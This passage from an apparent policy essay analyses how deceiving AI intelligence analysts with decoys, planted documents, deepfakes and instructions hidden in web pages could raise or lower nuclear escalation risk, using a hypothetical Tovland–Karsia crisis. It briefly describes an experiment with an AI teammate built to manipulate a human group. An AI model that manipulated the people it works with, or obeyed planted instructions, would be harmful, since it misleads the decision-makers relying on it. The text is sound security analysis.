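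Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that asks whether an offer is too good to be true. It uses part of Cicero, a *Diplomacy* program from Meta, to estimate how well each player will do after a given combination of moves. Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army east and promises to guard Italy's border. The detector calculates three differences:

- *Bait* is how much Italy would gain by agreeing if Austria kept its promise. If Italy's expected score would rise from 5 to 7, the bait is 2.
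- *Switch* is how much Italy would lose if it agreed and Austria broke the promise. If its score would be 2 instead of 7, the switch is 5.
- *Edge* is how much Austria, having decided to attack, would gain from Italy's agreement. If Austria's score would be 8 instead of 4, the edge is 4.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it. In a test on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. The language model Llama 3.1 8B did much worse. When it judged messages directly, it labeled nearly half of them deceptive, even though it was also given the position on the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves.

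The 95% figure doesn't show how many lies the detector missed. A detector that flagged only 20 messages, 19 of them lies, would have the same figure but miss 61 of the 80 lies. The detector's main measures also apply only to messages that propose a particular move, and only about a third of the lies in the twelve games were about moves.

As a rough comparison, a person judging the same 1,000 messages at the average rates in Bond and DePaulo's review of lie detection would flag about 38 lies and 359 truths, so fewer than one in ten flagged messages would be a lie. Experienced *Diplomacy* players might do better than people watching strangers, because they can study the board. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes games in which people played with Cicero and marked the messages they thought were deceptive, so researchers can compare those suspicions with what Cicero then did.

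A detector trained on human lies may also not recognise a machine's lies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people and language models can negotiate quite differently.

Tovland's analysts could ask the detector's three questions about any message from Karsia, including who would benefit if they believed it, but putting numbers on the answers would be much harder. Cicero learned the value of a position in a game with fixed rules and a visible board, while an island dispute has neither. *Diplomacy* also can't show whether deception starts wars, because the players are fighting from the beginning.

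### War games with human players

The most useful experiment would give one human crisis team an AI assessment that an enemy had secretly corrupted and another team the uncorrupted version. No published war game appears to have done this, though governments may have run classified ones. Several public games include part of this design.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), people played American national security officials in a crisis with China. The organisers randomly told each team that a new AI-enabled weapon system had high or low accuracy and that its crew had more or less training. The game tested how people respond to a system they know may be unreliable, whereas a victim of deception doesn't know that anything is wrong.

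The International Crisis War Game, described in *Wargames as Data* (2023), tests whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely. It does not cover AI. Teams with nuclear and cyber expertise spend three hours responding to a crisis. The plot is fixed and no opponent reacts to the players, which makes teams easier to compare but gives a deceiver no chance to adapt.

In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, a commercially available AI system played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries in an Arctic crisis. Both sides received deliberately incomplete information. The system applied coherent pressure through ambiguous and deniable operations, but it was poor at imitating the psychology of Russian leaders. The game did not test how the attachés would respond to a corrupted AI adviser.

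Experiments outside war gaming have come closer to testing a corrupted adviser. *Learning to Lie* tested two versions of an AI teammate that tried to manipulate a group's decisions, one using principles from cognitive psychology and the other learning from data about how people rate their teammates. Both harmed the human team. The task concerned how much influence to give each member of a small group, so it had neither the stakes nor the competing intelligence sources of a crisis.

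In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people playing a naval strategy game received advice from two AI systems, one for attack and one for defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision and often blamed the wrong system when something failed. Neither system was under enemy control, but if people misplace blame in the same way after a deception, Tovland might stop trusting the uncorrupted system and keep using the corrupted one.

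*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes unclassified war games in which officers use AI assistants to do intelligence work. This format would suit the missing experiment. The organisers could plant a false document in the assistant's files in half of the games, without telling the players which half, and compare how often each group noticed a problem or recommended escalation.

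## How deception of AI analysts could raise or lower escalation risk

A war game with a planted document could show whether false evidence changes a team's assessment. Whether that change leads to war depends on how certain leaders need to be before they act and what options they have short of fighting. Machine analysts that are easy to deceive would make some wars more likely. Machines that are very hard to deceive could also be dangerous, because nuclear-armed states rely on concealment to protect the weapons they would use to retaliate.

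### How sure a leader has to be

Suppose a leader believes that the chance of an attack is p. Acting when no attack is coming has a cost, C(false), and waiting when one is coming has another, C(miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false), and the expected cost of waiting is p × C(miss). Acting is therefore the better choice when

p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of an attack. In the earlier example of three reports from one telephone exchange, Tovland's staff put the chance of an attack at 95% if it trusted the exchange completely and 3% if it thought there was a 20% chance that Karsia controlled it. Tovland should therefore act on the first estimate and wait on the second. The decision changes when the staff puts the chance of Karsian control at about 2.7%,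 and no staff could estimate that chance so precisely.

Each possible response has its own threshold. The costs in this table are invented to show the range.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | Threshold | At 95% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order new satellite photographs | 1 to 99 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Send the fleet to sea | 1 to 9 | 10% | Act | Wait |
| Launch missiles that an attack would destroy | 1 to 1 | 50% | Act | Wait |
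| Launch missiles although submarines would survive to retaliate | 99 to 1 | 99% | Wait | Wait |

The difference between the last two rows is central to Horowitz's argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that the more confident a state is in its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He thinks states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. The same planted report could therefore do little harm in one country but start a war in another. Horowitz acknowledges that no empirical evidence settles how AI affects nuclear stability, so his argument, like most in this debate, is theoretical.

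### False warnings of attack

The most feared result of deception is a strike against a rival that was not attacking. In the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) describes two ways this could happen. An AI system that interprets warning data could report an attack that doesn't exist, or a fake video could persuade a leader directly.

American and Russian forces can launch as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles, which leaves a leader only a few minutes to decide. A long-range missile reaches its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. Dumbacher also notes that officials who receive a warning would look for confirmation in other sources, including social media and foreign news. A fake planted there could seem to confirm an unrelated sensor error.

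People have caught false warnings before. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a malfunction. In 1979 a training tape running on an American warning computer produced a false alarm. Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported the 1979 attack as real, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would show. Recognising the mistake required someone who could consider information beyond those data.

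How far Lin's argument applies depends on where the AI gets its data. In 1979, officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. An AI connected directly to those stations would have had the same evidence.

Faking a missile launch in a rival's classified warning data would probably require breaking into its network. Deception could also lead to war more slowly, without such access, if one side's precautions alarm the other. Suppose Karsia's decoys lead Tovland to put its missiles on alert. The alert is real, and Karsia's satellites will photograph it. Karsia's analysts may not know about the decoys, since planners keep deceptions secret even from colleagues. If these analysts had put the chance of a Tovland strike at 2%, and they consider an alert 20 times as likely if Tovland means to strike as if it doesn't, seeing the alert would raise their estimate to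 29%.

Lin's March 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, sets out three hypothetical scenarios. According to the issue's introduction, *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), AI contributes to escalation in these scenarios by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and disrupting the signals nuclear-armed states use to communicate their intentions.

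Lin argues that fakes can do harm even if no one fully believes them. In passages reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he describes a flood of plausible false leads that analysts have to treat as possibly meaningful. If Karsia plants 1,000 such leads and each takes ten minutes to check, Tovland's analysts spend about 167 hours checking them.

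Lin also claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments more than traditional intelligence does. The public record of the wars in Ukraine and Iran contains no example of this inside a government. The nearest case is the false AI-generated claim about the Chinese cargo ship, which nobody has traced to a deceiver. Scenarios like Lin's illustrate how a crisis could go wrong, but not how likely that is.

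### Who would fake an attack

A state may fake preparations for an attack to bluff its rival into a concession, but the rival may respond by attacking first. Suppose Karsia wants Tovland to give up an island. Tovland would do so if it put the chance of a Karsian missile strike at 20%, but would strike first at 60%, so Karsia wants Tovland's estimate to fall between those figures. If Tovland's AI system turns moderately worrying evidence into a high-confidence warning, it could push the estimate past 60%. Bluffing is therefore especially dangerous when a system is easy to deceive but its reaction is hard to control.

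Other deceivers may cause an alarm only as a side effect, as Karsia did with Tovland's missile alert.

A state can also fake signs that its *victim* is planning an attack. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Drollette summarises an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the accusation. In her view, he wanted to justify a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon in advance, and the nuclear threat was meant to protect 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops as they withdrew across the Dnipro River in Kherson. A false accusation is less likely to provoke a strike on the accuser than a fake build-up of the accuser's own forces. Russia aimed its claims at governments and the public, so they are not evidence of how AI analysts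 would respond.

### A third party that wants a war

A third party could plant signs of an attack without becoming the obvious target. Strategists use the term *catalytic* for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two others. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* says many people dismissed the idea because terrorists were unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon. It argues that the idea deserves another look because AI, cyberattacks and drones give small groups cheaper ways to provoke a war, and overloaded decision-makers tend to rely on quick intuition. Global Security Review applies a similar argument to India and Pakistan, suggesting that generative AI could let a third party write a false message tailored to persuade a particular person.

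The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan is the main real example in this debate. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on 10 May, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* reports on a paper by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, which says that AI-enabled disinformation distorted how people saw the fighting and could easily have led to a longer conflict. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* makes the same judgement in almost the same words, so the two assessments are probably not independent.

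A recording's spread on social media does not show that either government's analysts believed it. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the same day. Supporters of either side could have made the recording as easily as a third party.

Third parties also have fewer methods. They can post a fake video, write a false article or hide an instruction in a web page, but they can't easily put inflatable launchers beside Karsia's railway. Provenance checks are therefore more useful against third parties than against Karsia, because the checks would pass a genuine photograph of Karsia's decoys. A third party that breaks into a sensor network is an exception.

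### False reassurance and disbelieved warnings

Deception can also start a war by making an attack look easy. Suppose Karsia would gain 10 points from seizing the island by surprise and lose 10 if Tovland's fleet were waiting. With a 30% chance of surprise, Karsia expects to lose 4 points, so it does not attack. If it thinks its hidden instruction raises that chance to 60%, it expects to gain 2. Karsia may therefore attack even if it overestimates how easily it can deceive Tovland's system.

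If leaders learn that their AI system has been fooled, they may stop believing it even when it is right. Horowitz describes three stages in how people respond to a new technology. They trust it too much at first, then too little after accidents or disappointments, and eventually learn roughly how good it is. He warns that in the middle stage, a military might reject software that could have exposed a false alarm.

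An exposed deception could push a government from the first stage to the second in a day. A rival could even arrange the exposure. But some distrust of AI may be useful when a government is deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that a little undeserved doubt about a missile-warning program could offset people's tendency to defer to it.

### If machines are hard to deceive

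AI systems that assessed a rival accurately would prevent both needless alarms and surprise attacks, and they might help rivals reassure each other. Hersman, Younis and colleagues say in the CSIS report *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that monitoring nuclear activity could be highly stabilising if it confirmed a state's promise not to attack. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that current warning systems are partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. If software also recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to consider their response.

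However, software that reliably recognises a decoy can also recognise a real launcher. Suppose Karsia has 40 mobile missile launchers and 160 convincing decoys, while Tovland has 100 weapons that each destroy whatever they hit. If Tovland can't tell the launchers from the decoys, it will destroy about 20 launchers on average, and the other 20 can retaliate. If its software identifies 38 of the launchers, Tovland can destroy those 38 and leave only two to retaliate. Tovland then has more reason to strike first in a crisis, and Karsia has more reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

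Submarines raise the same problem because they are safe only while hidden. Lin lists AI-assisted submarine tracking as one way AI could increase nuclear risk, since a state that could find its rival's submarines might be more willing to try a disarming strike.

Even an attacker that can find weapons may fail to destroy them. Horowitz points out that it would have to track every mobile launcher at once and pass the locations to its own forces, and the launchers could move before its weapons arrived. Tracking submarines would require huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and a way to communicate underwater, and a better recognition model provides none of these. But a state may react without proof that its weapons are vulnerable. Hersman and colleagues suggest that North Korea, for example, might treat any American surveillance aircraft as a threat to its mobile missiles if it believed the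 United States could find and destroy them.

Accurate AI analysts would also expose bluffs. A state that can't make 12 inflatable launchers pass for a brigade might drop the threat, or it might send the real brigade and increase the chance of an accident. Weak states also bluff to discourage attacks. Magruder did this at Yorktown by marching his men around to make them look more numerous, and better observation could have revealed how few he had.

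A rival that can't deceive a sensor might try to disable it instead. Hersman and colleagues warn of *entanglement*, in which a state can't tell whether an action threatens its conventional forces or its nuclear ones. Until the mid-1980s the United States used its warning satellites only to detect nuclear missile launches, but their successors also serve conventional operations. According to Hersman and colleagues, some Chinese experts have argued for attacking these satellites in a conventional war so that China's regional missile strikes would succeed. Washington might then conclude that China was blinding it before a nuclear attack.

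Jamming could cause the same mistake even though its effects are temporary. Lin describes another version, in which an AI is authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons, and the satellites turn out to serve nuclear forces too. Making software harder to deceive could therefore increase the danger to the sensors that supply its data, unless the state has enough of them that losing a few does not matter.

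### Deception that protects retaliatory forces

Geist argues that deception could prevent AI from making nuclear forces easy to find. He was answering writers such as Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, who warned that cheap sensors and large-scale data analysis were making even mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. Lin, reviewing Geist's book, calls it absurd to think that nuclear states would let this happen without responding. States added multiple warheads and decoys to ballistic missiles when defences threatened them, and air forces used jamming, clouds of reflective strips and low-altitude flight when radar exposed their bombers. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side designing countermeasures.

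On this view, Karsia's 160 decoys make war less likely because they make a first strike unattractive. They can do this without misleading Tovland about Karsia's plans, and even if Tovland knows that most of the launchers are fake, so long as it can't tell which. A state may want its rival to know that it uses decoys, since deterrence depends on the rival believing that some weapons would survive.

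Deception about where a rival's forces are can therefore reduce the temptation to strike first, whereas deception about what it intends can create a false alarm or hide an attack. Geist and writers such as Dumbacher disagree in large part because they are mostly discussing different kinds of deception.

The same decoy can both protect a state's forces and affect what a rival thinks the state intends, which is the main weakness of Geist's argument as a guide to policy. An inflatable launcher in the north may protect the real launchers but also look like preparation for a strike from the north. Insight Turkey lists AI-generated deepfakes among the components of Geist's fog-of-war machines, and it is hard to see how a fake speech could protect a submarine without also affecting the rival's view of the state's intentions.

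A software update might expose a type of decoy overnight, while countermeasures can take years to build. The owner of the decoys may not know whether they still work. Karsia can test them on its own simulation of Tovland's sensors, but if Tovland quietly improves its model, Karsia could trust decoys that no longer protect anything. It could also panic about decoys that still work. Decoys would also offer less protection if, as Lin thinks possible, a searching computer seldom faces the worst case.

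### When neither side knows

In a crisis, both governments would probably be unsure whether the AI systems had been fooled. Tovland's officials might agree on all the evidence but disagree about whether the chance that Karsia controls the telephone exchange is 1% or 5%. At 1%, the chance of attack is 21%, and at 5%, it is 6%. Even if both calculations were correct, with a 10% threshold for sending the fleet to sea, one official would recommend sending it and the other would recommend waiting.

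They could average the two suspicions to get 3%, which puts the chance of attack at about 9%. Averaging is defensible, but a slightly different guess would reverse the decision.

Karsia is also uncertain. If Tovland's fleet stays in port, Tovland's AI system may have identified the decoys as fake, failed to detect them, or reported them to a leader who ignored the report. Each explanation suggests a different next move. A Karsian commander who assumes the deception failed might add to the first dozen decoys and provoke a strike.

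Experience may not resolve this uncertainty. People reach Horowitz's third stage, in which their trust matches a technology's performance, only if they find out when it was wrong. A successful deception that nobody discovers goes into the record as a correct assessment, and when a false alarm prompts an alert, the alert may appear to have deterred an attack. Tovland could become more confident in its system because Karsia fooled it.

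Hersman and colleagues describe decision-makers who have more information than they can interpret. Some fail to decide, while others fall back on their existing beliefs, including their beliefs about technology. They contrast technology sceptics, who discard a system's output because they can't see how it reached its conclusion, with "true believers", who accept it because the system seems advanced. In Tovland, the two groups might make opposite errors after reading the same accurate page.

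A leader who can't decide whether to act does no harm by waiting if the danger is a needless strike, but gives Karsia what it wants if Karsia's ships are already approaching the island. The effect of uncertainty also depends on what the leader is unsure about. Doubt that a first strike would find all of a rival's missiles should discourage one, but not knowing whether that rival is about to fire can encourage it. A crisis could easily involve both doubts, so uncertainty alone doesn't reliably make either side more cautious.

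### Whether people and slow decisions contain the danger

Some experts think these fears are exaggerated. Horowitz, who presents both sides, makes this case in the most detail. Many alarming scenarios assume that governments would act against their own interests. Armed forces want systems that work, they test them before use, and they dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

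In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear AI a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and ordinary office work. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* rejects both the hype and the fear, and argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy most by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

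Keeping a human in the loop answers the fear that a machine might launch missiles by itself, but not the fear that it might mislead the person who decides. Lin points out that software could handle everything from the sensor data to a confident recommendation, and a leader who approved it would still count as a human in the loop, even with no other information with which to judge it. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon's priority is intelligence analysis, which is also where Karsia's decoys and false article would enter. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) say the danger is that current AI could worsen people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

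Slow decisions are a stronger protection than simply having a person involved. In October 1962, President Kennedy had nearly a week after the missiles were discovered before he announced his response. Most crises leave time for a new photograph or a telephone call, and leaders have good reasons to hesitate before starting a nuclear war over one report. But extra time helps only if it brings information from a source the deceiver hasn't reached. A staff that spends three days rereading documents the deceiver has tampered with may become more certain of the wrong answer.

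### Independent channels

*Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde 2025) looks for protection against deepfakes in institutions rather than in better detection software. For crisis assessment, the most valuable institutional measure is probably a source that the rival can't control. In the telephone exchange example, one report from such a source raised Tovland's estimate from 3% to 23%, past the 10% threshold.

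States have to prepare these channels before they need them. Tovland could keep a small team that sees the original images and intercepts but not the machine's summary, and require the team's agreement before raising the alert level. The team would need the option to report that the evidence is insufficient, since forcing it to choose between two explanations would give the deceiver another chance to mislead it.

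Dumbacher goes further and would keep AI out of nuclear early warning altogether. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, so developers would have to train a warning model largely on missile tests and synthetic data. She would allow AI to compare photographs of bombers at airfields, but wants people to keep reporting incoming missiles. She also wants officials in urgent national-security conference calls to consider only verified, unaltered data. This last rule would have helped in 1979 only if somebody had noticed that the data came from a tape.

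She also recommends clearer labels. The American agency that analyses satellite imagery already marks reports that contain machine-generated content. A leader who saw that label would know to ask more questions, but couldn't tell from it whether the underlying source was planted.

Gathering new evidence during a crisis can itself cause escalation, a risk Hersman and colleagues call *provocation*. A rival may mistake a reconnaissance drone for an armed one, or think a cyber intrusion meant only to copy files is preparation for an attack. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, saying the drone was in Iranian airspace, which the United States disputed. The United States reportedly prepared retaliatory strikes and called them off at the last minute. A satellite avoids this problem because it can check on a missile brigade without entering the rival's airspace.

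### Imposed delay

Dumbacher suggests requiring time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind an American nuclear first strike, or making the president consult congressional leaders before ordering one. She argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because it could retaliate after an attack.

The benefit of delay depends on how often it would expose a false alarm. Suppose a leader who is ready to strike thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack is real, and waiting a day would expose a false alarm 80% of the time. Waiting is then worthwhile if the extra damage from a real attack during that day would be less than 80% of the damage from a needless strike. The extra damage could easily stay below that limit for a state with hidden submarines, but might not for a state whose missiles all sit in known silos.

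Governments can make delay more acceptable by changing their forces. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so false indications of an attack would be less dangerous, though he doesn't say whether the United States should give up these missiles. Small nuclear states can't make such a change as easily as the United States, and Horowitz thinks they may be the states most tempted by automation.

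A mandatory delay could also help an attacker that knows about it. Tovland could reduce this risk by applying the delay only to nuclear use, so that the fleet could still sail at once.

### Direct contact between leaders

If a third party planted the evidence, Karsia and Tovland both benefit from discovering it, and a call between their leaders might be enough to expose the deception. If Karsia planted it, its leader can lie on the call, as Soviet officials lied to Washington about Cuba. But if the bluff had alarmed Tovland too much, a call would still let Karsia end it by revealing where the inflatable launchers are and letting Tovland photograph one being deflated. In Payne's simulated crises, no model ever sent its opponent a message saying that an escalation had been an accident, although the truth might have helped.

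The recipient also has to be able to verify the call, since the leader's voice is easy to fake. A permanent line with codes agreed in advance is safer than a call to an ordinary phone.

The United States and China have had a presidential telephone link since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, though Dumbacher wrote in December 2025 that Washington had a crisis hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing. The links with China have been unreliable. In February 2023, for example, China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

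On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could let one government warn the other that an AI system had malfunctioned or been fed false data. Its value against deception would depend on whether military officers could reach it within minutes and whether either government would admit that its system had been fooled, since admitting this would show the other side which deceptions work.

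### Pledges not to interfere with warning systems

Rivals could also agree not to tamper with each other's warning systems. A similar 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of signs of interference with missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Their 1972 treaty on missile defence banned interference with the satellites used to verify compliance.

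Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to keep people involved in early warning. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that pledge doesn't cover the information people would use to make that decision.

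Lin is sceptical of international limits on AI because even an inspector standing beside a computer can't learn its purpose without examining the code that is running, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile silo. A ban on interference is somewhat easier to monitor because it concerns the effects on the victim. A state will usually notice that someone has destroyed its satellite, but it may never notice poisoned data, and if it does, it may not be able to prove who was responsible.

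A pledge would also have to specify which deceptions it prohibits. Nuclear states are unlikely to promise to stop hiding submarines or using decoys, and by Geist's reasoning, such a promise might make war more likely. They might accept a narrower ban on hacking missile-warning networks and feeding them false reports of launches. That ban would still allow Karsia to set up its inflatable launchers, publish its article and hide instructions in the text.
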